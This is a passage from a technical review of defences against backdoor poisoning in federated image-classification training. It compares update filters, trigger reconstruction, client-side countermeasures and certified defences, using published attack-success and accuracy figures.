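| Defence | ASR | Malicious updates let through | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
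| None | 87.0% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 100% | 86.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 21.8% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 5.2% | 84.5% |

Multi-Krum did well without being given the number of attackers. In every round, the server rejected the two worst-scoring of the ten updates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept the attack success rate below 3%, while clipping with noise left it at 66.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

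Splitting the trigger into four pieces didn't help the attackers get past these defences. On CIFAR-10, the split attack's ASR was 3.0% under Multi-Krum, 8.8% under FLAME and 6.6% under FLTrust, each lower than with the whole trigger. This contradicts the 2020 claim that split triggers are stealthier, at least for these filters.

The two studies agree on Multi-Krum but not on FLAME, which left a backdoor success rate of 27.7% here and 84.2% in Dao's test. They disagree on how well FLAME detects malicious updates, since it rejected 78% of them in one study and 11.5% in the other. Several differences in the set-ups could explain this.

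One possible explanation for the gap is the attackers' training. Lian's malicious clients made six passes over their data while honest clients made two, so their updates had more opportunity to drift from the honest ones. An attacker who trains less is harder to spot but plants a weaker backdoor. The number of stamped images can't explain the gap, because Lian's attackers stamped only 5 of every 64, compared with 20 of 64 in the other study, which should have made them less conspicuous.

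The number of attackers also matters, because two or more in the same round can support each other in the clustering. With ten malicious clients out of 100, about 26% of rounds contain at least two of them, compared with only about 5% when there are four.

The way the code handles batch normalisation may matter as much. A ResNet-18's batch-normalisation layers rescale the values inside the network and keep running averages of them. Clients send these averages back with the weights, and the averages can be much larger. Lian's group at first let the defences process the averages along with the weights, and all 20 FLAME runs on CIFAR-10 broke down within eight rounds. When they repeated the runs with the averages left out of the defences' calculations, Multi-Krum's ASR fell, but FLTrust let through about 60% of malicious updates instead of 26%. Dao's group don't say how they handled the averages.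 They warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size, and that poor tuning could make it reject honest clients.

Lian's starting model was also more accurate, at about 83% before the attack compared with 74% for Dao's. Honest updates to a less accurate model may vary more, leaving no tight cluster for FLAME to find. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each one matters. The attackers' longer training and the handling of the running averages seem the most likely explanations, because both directly change the distances that FLAME measures.

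A third comparison, *BackDFL* (2026), doesn't settle the matter. It benchmarks training without a central server, and found FLAME among the strongest defences overall, while Multi-Krum and a method called MMAD weakened the most when client data were non-IID. Its tests include IBA, a pattern tuned to the model, which is harder to stop.

Rejecting updates can't fully stop such a pattern on CIFAR-10, because it partly works even without poisoning. In Dao's tests, IBA reached a 100% attack success rate on that dataset under every defence except robust learning rate.

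### Newer defences

AlignIns, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, had a lower average ASR than the six rival defences in their main tests with IID data. It gives each update two scores. The first is the cosine between the update and the current global model's weights. For the second, the server takes a majority vote on the sign of each weight's change, as in robust learning rate. It then counts how often the client's sign matches the majority among the 30% of weights that the client changed most. Leaving out small changes makes the comparison clearer because their signs are nearly random.

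For each score x, the server computes how far the client is from the median, in standard deviations:

z_i = (x_i − median)/σ

The server rejects any client if either of its z-scores is above 1 or below −1. For example, if the median client agrees with the majority on 70% of its important weights and σ is 5 percentage points, a client that agrees on 62% has a z-score of −1.6 and is rejected. The server clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

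| AlignIns on CIFAR-10, BadNets pattern | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clients, IID | 1.9–2.2% | 88.6% |
| 100 clients, 20 picked per round, IID | 0.9% | 85.0% |
| 100 clients, 20 picked per round, non-IID | 1.9% | 79.5% |

A fifth of the clients were malicious. A hypothetical filter that removed every malicious update left an attack success rate of 2.1% in the first setting, so AlignIns had in effect stopped the attack.

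The defense's parts depend heavily on each other when data are non-IID. The sign check alone left an ASR of 94.1%, the cosine check alone 77.6%, and the two together 47.0%. Adding clipping lowered it to 1.7%. This large effect is surprising because the attack doesn't enlarge its updates. Malicious updates may still have been longer than honest ones, or clipping may have kept the early rounds close enough to normal for the two checks to work later.

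A limit of one standard deviation is also strict. If honest scores followed a bell curve and there were no attackers, each check would reject about 32% of clients, and two independent checks would reject about 53%. Even so, with 20 IID clients and no attack, accuracy fell by less than one point.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) tests AlignIns and proposes FedDAB, which builds on the same kind of sign check. FedDAB also uses each client's signs from the previous three rounds and changes how clients train so that honest updates become more alike. The table compares the two defenses on Fashion-MNIST, again with a BadNets pattern.

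| Malicious share of clients | AlignIns | FedDAB |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 4.2% |

AlignIns therefore held up in tests published with a rival defence, even when the share of attackers exceeded the limit in its theory, which is somewhat less than a third of the clients. But Lian's results show that Fashion-MNIST is an easy dataset for defences, and in the standard set-up all 20 clients took part in every round. The main comparison in the FedDAB paper takes the ASR from the round with the highest clean accuracy, which may not be the round in which the backdoor was strongest. The figures for FedDAB come only from the paper that proposes it, and neither Dao's nor Lian's tests include AlignIns or FedDAB.

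Herath and colleagues point out that most defences have been tested against only a narrow range of fixed trigger patterns, so good results with a white square may not carry over to a different-looking trigger. Attackers can also make their updates look ordinary, which weakens any rule that relies on malicious updates standing out.

### What filtering costs

The first drawback of these defenses is lower accuracy on clean data. In tests by Dao and colleagues without an attacker, plain averaging reached 74.8%. Norm clipping lowered accuracy only slightly, to 73.3%. The trimmed mean reached 70.8%, the geometric median 68.9% and Krum 68.2%, while the median fell to 54.1%. When clients hold different classes, only a few may have examples of trucks, for instance, and the median ignores changes that only a few clients make.

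These defenses also reject honest updates. In rounds without any malicious client, FLAME rejected 39.3% of updates and DeepSight 25.6%. Multi-Krum rejected 0.0%, but only because Dao's group had configured it to reject none. Lian's version of Multi-Krum always rejected two updates in ten, although a round contained only 0.4 malicious ones on average. By that count, it rejected about 17% of honest updates.

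Which honest clients a filter rejects matters more than how many. Rejecting them at random would only slow the model's learning. But these filters reject unusual updates, so they may exclude a client with rare data round after round. In a hospital network, that client could be the only clinic that treats a rare disease. Excluding it would barely lower average accuracy on common test images.

Needing clean data on the server is also a drawback. A hundred images are easy to find for a public benchmark but not when the data are private medical scans, and a company that could collect representative data might not need federated learning. Dao's group left FLTrust out of their tests for this reason.

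Computing time was not an obstacle with ten clients per round. The robust rules took between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.35 for plain averaging. But methods that compare every pair of clients scale badly, because ten clients form 45 pairs and 1,000 form almost half a million. In a later version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues say that computing overhead and lost accuracy limit where some defences can be used.

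### When the server can't see the updates

Nearly all these defences require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. As Lian and colleagues note, a server that sees only the sum has no signal for a filter to use. It can't compute the median of the updates, or the distance or cosine between two of them. It can still add noise to the total, but noise alone does little against a backdoor. Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client would skip that step unless the protocol required it to prove its update's length.

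The operator thus has to choose between filtering the updates and keeping them private. Methods that track a client's history, such as FoolsGold, FLDetector and FedDAB, also require the server to recognise each client across rounds.

One possible compromise is for the server to check groups of clients. In a large system, it may run secure aggregation on each group and see only the group's total. Suppose a group has 100 clients, and their updates all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, roughly as in the 2018 experiments. The total has length √100 = 10, whether or not one client is malicious. If a malicious client enlarges its update 100 times, the total grows to about 100, and the server can clip or discard it, though discarding it also loses 99 honest updates. The server could still detect model replacement this way, but a patient attacker who sends ordinary updates would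 be even harder to find than before.

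## Can the trigger be found or removed from the data or the model?

A backdoor has to respond to its trigger, so a defender with a copy of the model can search for the pattern without looking at any updates. The search works well for small fixed patterns. If the defender has thousands of clean images, retraining the model to ignore the pattern can then almost erase the backdoor. With only 100 clean images, the same method left the trigger working on 12% to 58% of images in federated CIFAR-10 models. Other defences act earlier, either by having honest clients train the model to resist likely triggers or by using software to remove stamped images before training. One defence has been proven to work, but only against weak attacks.

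### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is the best-known search method and was developed for centralised training. It measures how much of an image has to change before a network assigns every image to one chosen class. In a network without a backdoor, getting trucks, cats and ships all classified as birds takes a large change. In a backdoored network, the attacker's trigger does this with a few pixels, so the smallest change that works can't be much larger than the trigger.

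The method describes an unknown trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the pattern gives it a colour. Stamping them on an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each class y_t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

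over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output, and the loss ℓ is small when that output is y_t. The term |m| is the sum of all mask values, which measures the trigger's size, and λ controls how much size counts. The search uses the same kind of step-by-step adjustment as training, but it changes the mask and pattern and leaves the network alone. Wang's team adjusted λ along the way so that the result sent more than 99% of the images to y_t.

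Repeating this for every class gives one mask size per class. The defender then checks whether any of them is abnormally small:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median, and the factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. A class counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose ten classes need masks of 12, 45, 50, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66 and 70 pixels. The median is 56.5 and the MAD is 6.5, so the first class has an index of 44.5/(1.4826 × 6.5) = 4.6 and counts as infected. The second has an index of 1.2 and does not.

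All six backdoored networks tested had an index above 3, and the clean networks stayed below 2. False alarms were rare except in a network that recognised 1,283 faces, where the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the backdoored one. The reconstructed patterns appeared in the right place when the backdoor came from stamped training images, though they were often a little smaller than the originals. On MNIST, for example, the mask had a size of 12, while the attacker's pattern used 16 pixels.

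The search fits one mask to all the images and looks for an unusually small result, so it depends on the trigger being small and looking the same on every image. White squares were no longer outliers above 14×14 pixels (19% of the image) on GTSRB, or above about 18% of the image on MNIST. The patterns in most federated experiments cover about 2%, well below these limits. Giving each pixel of the square a random colour didn't hide the trigger. But Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods miss triggers that aren't a fixed pattern, such as a change in the style of the whole picture.

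### Retraining against the trigger

Once the defender has reconstructed a trigger, the model is simple to repair. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on this set for one pass. The table compares this with one pass over clean images alone.

| Attack success rate (ASR) | Before | After training with the reconstructed trigger | After training on clean images only |
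|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on MNIST and 3.6 on GTSRB. Clean images alone do little to remove the backdoor because nothing in them directly contradicts it, whereas an image of a truck stamped with the trigger and correctly labeled "truck" does.

The reconstructed trigger can also show which neurons to remove. On GTSRB, the 1% of neurons that responded most strongly to it could set off the backdoor by themselves. But Wang's team had to remove about 30% of the neurons in that layer to bring the ASR close to zero, because other neurons could also set off the backdoor, and this lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Removing neurons from the last convolutional layer worked better. In all four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, it brought the ASR below 1% and reduced accuracy by less than a point.

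### Repairing a federated model with 100 images

A server in federated learning rarely has 10% of the training data. Lian and colleagues tried three repairs on CIFAR-10 models that four malicious clients had attacked for 200 rounds, using only 100 clean images:

- Fine-tuning trains the model on the clean images for five passes.
- Fine-pruning first removes channels (groups of neurons that share a filter) according to how active they are on clean images, until accuracy drops by more than a point. It then fine-tunes the rest. The hope is that channels with little to do on clean images serve the backdoor.
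- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and trains on images that carry it, with their correct labels.

The table shows how often the complete trigger worked before and after each repair. The malicious clients had trained either on the whole trigger or each on one strip of it.

| Network and position of the strips | Training | Before | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
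| ResNet-18, close together | Whole | 87.0% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18, close together | Split | 86.4% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | Whole | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | Split | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 58.4% |
| VGG-11, close together | Whole | 81.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 27.7% |
| VGG-11, close together | Split | 75.4% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 19.0% |

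Fine-pruning and fine-tuning did not help here, and on VGG-11 the backdoor became slightly stronger. They also lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, presumably because 100 images are too few to train on safely. Neural Cleanse weakened the backdoor considerably but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

In all 30 models, the search reconstructed a trigger that sent 99% of images to the target label. But that trigger isn't necessarily the attacker's, and training against it removed only part of the response to the attacker's trigger. The small dataset probably made this worse, since the 2019 repair of MNIST had about 6,000 images. The two repairs also involved different networks and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

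Split training leaves several partly working triggers in the model, so a repair might remove the full trigger but miss a single strip. No model repaired with Neural Cleanse lost the full trigger while keeping a strip that worked on half the images, and the best single strip worked on at most about 23% of images on average.

After the repair, the split trigger in the corners still worked on 58.4% of images, against 35.4% for the whole trigger. Part of this gap arises because the split trigger was stronger before the repair. In the toy model of margins, the repair lowered the push towards the target label by 2.9 for the whole trigger and by 2.5 for the split one. If it had lowered both by 2.9, the split trigger would still have worked on about 51% of images, so only about a third of the 23-point gap suggests that the split trigger is more resistant to the repair.

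Running the repair several times might work better. When Wang's team put nine squares in different positions into one GTSRB model, all with the same target label, one run found and removed only one of them. Three runs brought the attack success rate for all nine below 5%. Lian's group ran the repair only once, after the attack was over. If malicious clients keep taking part in training after the repair, they can put the backdoor back.

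### Honest clients that train against the trigger

Honest clients can also search for triggers during training. In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client uses its own images to reconstruct triggers from the global model it receives. The client then stamps these triggers on some of its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them along with its ordinary data, so its update directly counteracts the backdoor.

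Searching for a separate trigger between every pair of classes would be slow, since ten classes form 90 ordered pairs and the 43 classes of GTSRB form 1,806. Each client therefore starts with one quick search per target class and uses the results to choose promising pairs, which it saves for later rounds. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it searches in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has.

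Once the model is in use, FLIP also withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, which was 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The training against triggers makes the model less confident about stamped images, so many of them fall below the threshold.

In the harder of the two main tests, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, and the attack started after the model had converged. The table shows the ASR with each part of FLIP alone and with both parts together.

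| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Threshold only | 51.8% | 98.5% | 83.1% |
| Training against triggers only | 22.4% | 30.7% | 52.5% |
| Both | 1.9% | 17.7% | 22.9% |

Both parts contribute to the improvement, and on CIFAR-10 the threshold accounts for almost half of it. Without the threshold, the model still gave the target label to more than half of the stamped images. Declining to answer is good enough for some uses, such as a photo app that can leave a picture unlabeled, but a car still has to react to a road sign.

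The threshold also rejects some ordinary images, and these rejections count as errors. With both parts, clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.6% on MNIST, from 80.4% to 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 77.8% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10. Raising the MNIST threshold to 0.7 halved the remaining ASR to 0.9% but lowered accuracy to 88.9%.

Zhang and colleagues' own results for Krum contradict their claim that all existing defences failed in this test. On MNIST, Krum held the ASR to 0.1% with a clean accuracy of 97.6%, better than FLIP on both counts. On Fashion-MNIST, the two were about equal. FLIP was clearly better on CIFAR-10, where Krum's ASR was slightly lower (18.8%) but its clean accuracy was only 40.3%. Against attackers who each took part in only one round, simple filters were enough. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean left an ASR of 5.8% and an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 7.8% and 73.4% for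 FLIP.

The defence depends heavily on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. In the same single-round test, training against randomly chosen patterns left the ASR at about 81%, the same as without a defence, while training against the attacker's real trigger lowered it to 2.6%. FLIP came fairly close to the real trigger without having access to it. Attackers who knew about FLIP and added reconstructed triggers to their own poisoned training couldn't restore the backdoor, but on CIFAR-10 they lowered the model's accuracy to 60.1%.

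The paper calls FLIP "provable", but its theorem covers only one honest and one malicious client who train a single-layer classifier. If the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel, the model's loss on stamped images is at least as high with FLIP as without it. Under these conditions, FLIP can't make things worse by this measure, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement or give an upper limit on the ASR. The evidence that FLIP works comes from the experiments, including one in the theorem's own setting, where the ASR under continuous attack fell from 63.8% to 4.9%.

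### Reading the trigger from gradients

Reconstructing triggers by repeated search is too slow for checking every client's model in every round. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method, in which the server passes a few clean images through a client's model and calculates the gradient for each pixel. The gradient shows how changing that pixel would move the output towards a given class. These gradients mostly reflect the individual image if the model is clean, but if it is backdoored, the trigger's pixels stand out on image after image.

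The server averages the gradients over several images to remove the individual detail and keeps the pixels with the strongest signal. It stamps the resulting pattern on the images and repeats the calculation to sharpen it. This produces one candidate trigger for every client and class. To pick out the suspicious ones, the server measures their total variation:

TV(x) = Σ (|x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|)

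Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A solid 4×4 square on an empty background has a total variation of 16, one for each pixel edge along its border, while sixteen isolated pixels have 64. A low value suggests a compact trigger. The server adds each suspicious pattern to clean images, and if the client's model changes its predictions to the target label, the server treats that model as backdoored. It then uses the patterns that caused this change to test the remaining clients' models.

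DeTrigger sets the weights that respond most strongly to the trigger to zero and includes the rest in the average, instead of discarding the whole backdoored model, because malicious clients may hold useful data. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with ten clients, of whom only the five malicious ones had any 7s, 8s or 9s. Discarding the malicious clients' models stopped the backdoor but badly damaged recognition of those digits.

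In DeTrigger's main tests, 25 of 100 clients were malicious and stamped a red square on a quarter of their images. In the best case, with a small network on CIFAR-100, DeTrigger reduced the backdoor's success rate by 98.9% in relative terms. It checked 50 clients in about 0.7 seconds per round, while Neural Cleanse took about three minutes, 251 times as long. With one clean image, DeTrigger blocked roughly 60% of the attack, and with ten it blocked noticeably more.

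The reconstructions were less clear on larger photographs with a ResNet-18, though removing weights still worked. An attacker could try to counter the defence by scattering the trigger's pixels so that its total variation is high. Lee and colleagues tried some patterns with gaps, which they reconstructed less accurately but still suppressed. They suggest changing the threshold if an attacker deliberately raises the total variation, but they report no test of this.

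### Cleaning the images before training

If no client trained on stamped images, there would be no backdoor to remove. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, clean each client's data before local training, one class at a time:

1. The software adds a harmless pattern of its own to every image in the class, as a common baseline.
2. It reduces each image to a few numbers that capture the main differences between images (principal component analysis) and sorts the images into two groups.
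3. It treats the larger group as clean and the smaller one as suspicious, provided that the two are clearly separate.
4. It takes the harmless pattern off again and removes the suspicious images.
5. It works out where the suspicious images share a pattern, and blurs that region in the remaining images that most resemble them.

The tests of FL-PBM used ten classes each of German and Belgian road signs, with a faint triangle in the corner as the trigger. In each round, 30% of the clients were malicious and stamped the trigger on between 30% and 70% of their images in the source class. With plain averaging, the attack success rate mostly stayed between 90% and 100%. With FL-PBM, it ended at about 5% or less in all eight settings. Clean accuracy ended above 93% with IID data and between about 86% and 90% with non-IID data.

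The third step assumes that stamped images are a minority within their class. Suppose a client has 150 images of each of ten classes. If it stamps 70% of the images in one other class and gives them the target label, the target class contains 105 stamped images and 150 real ones, and the method can work. An attacker who wants the trigger to work on any image might instead stamp 30% of the images in each of the other nine classes. The target class would then contain 405 stamped images and 150 real ones, and the software would remove the real ones.

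A bigger problem is that the cleaning runs on the attacker's own machine, so a malicious client that controls its training can skip it. Wehbi and colleagues therefore assume a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose code the device's owner can't change, but they don't test one. The protection would also have to cover the training, or the attacker could put the stamped images back after the cleaning. Without such hardware, FL-PBM helps only against an attacker who can add images to a client's data but can't change its software. Shejwalkar's group considered that kind of attacker more realistic at large scale, so the method could still be useful.

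### A guarantee for weak attacks

None of the methods described so far is guaranteed to stop an attack that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain strength can change the model's answer. One example is CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning), from 2021. After each round, the server shrinks the global model's weights if their overall length exceeds a limit, then adds random noise to every weight. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and uses the answer that most of them give.

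The guarantee applies to one test image at a time. If the vote is clear enough and the attack weak enough, the answer is the same as it would have been if the malicious clients had trained on unstamped images. No fixed number of pixels counts as weak enough, because the proof combines the size of the change to each training image with the share of images that carry it, the number of malicious clients, how much they enlarge their updates and how long they train. If one of these is larger, the others must be smaller for the guarantee to hold. Zhang and colleagues describe such certificates as covering backdoors of relatively limited magnitude. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a pattern that already fools an unpoisoned model, because the poisoning didn't change the answer.

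A simplified calculation shows why the limit is tight. Suppose that poisoning moves the final model's weights by a total distance d, and the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σ. If the leading class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the leading class is sure to stay ahead as long as

d < (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With 90% of the votes against 10%, d can be up to 1.28σ. Lian and colleagues measured what noise costs on CIFAR-10 when they tuned clipping with noise, a related defence without a certificate.

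| Noise per weight (σ) | Loss of clean accuracy | Largest shift covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.8 points | 0.0006 |
| 0.001 | 2.1 points | 0.0013 |
| 0.002 | 4.7 points | 0.0026 |
| 0.005 | 16.1 points | 0.0064 |

In the same set-up, one clipped malicious update could move the model by up to 0.48, 75 times the largest shift in the table. CRFL's own proof gives a stronger guarantee, because each clean round after the attack adds noise that makes the poisoned and unpoisoned models harder to tell apart. This helps much more against a single early attack than against clients who keep sending malicious updates until the end.

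### What each method needs

The methods differ in who has to run them and in how much the server has to see.

| Method | Who runs it | Clean images on the server | Needs each client's model | Could work with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Server, on the finished model | 100 at least, thousands for a thorough repair | No | Yes |
| Fine-pruning, fine-tuning | Server, on the finished model | More than 100 | No | Yes |
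| FLIP | Honest clients | None | No | Yes |
| DeTrigger | Server, in every round | About ten | Yes | No |
| FL-PBM | All clients, on protected hardware | None | No | Yes |
| CRFL | Server, in every round | None | No | Yes, but with an unchecked assumption |

The last column is inferred from the inputs each method needs, not from tests. Under secure aggregation, the server still has the global model, which is all Neural Cleanse needs. CRFL can clip the global model's weights and add noise to them without access to individual clients' updates. But its guarantee assumes limits on how many clients are malicious and how much they scale up their updates, and a server that receives only the sum of the updates can't check either.

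FLIP requires the least work from the server and the most from the clients. Every honest client has to reconstruct triggers as well as train, and enough honest clients must take part to outweigh the malicious ones. In the tests, six of every ten participating clients were honest. The server could also run DeTrigger's gradient calculation on the global model, but it could then no longer tell which clients had sent the backdoor, and it would have to remove weights that honest clients had also trained.
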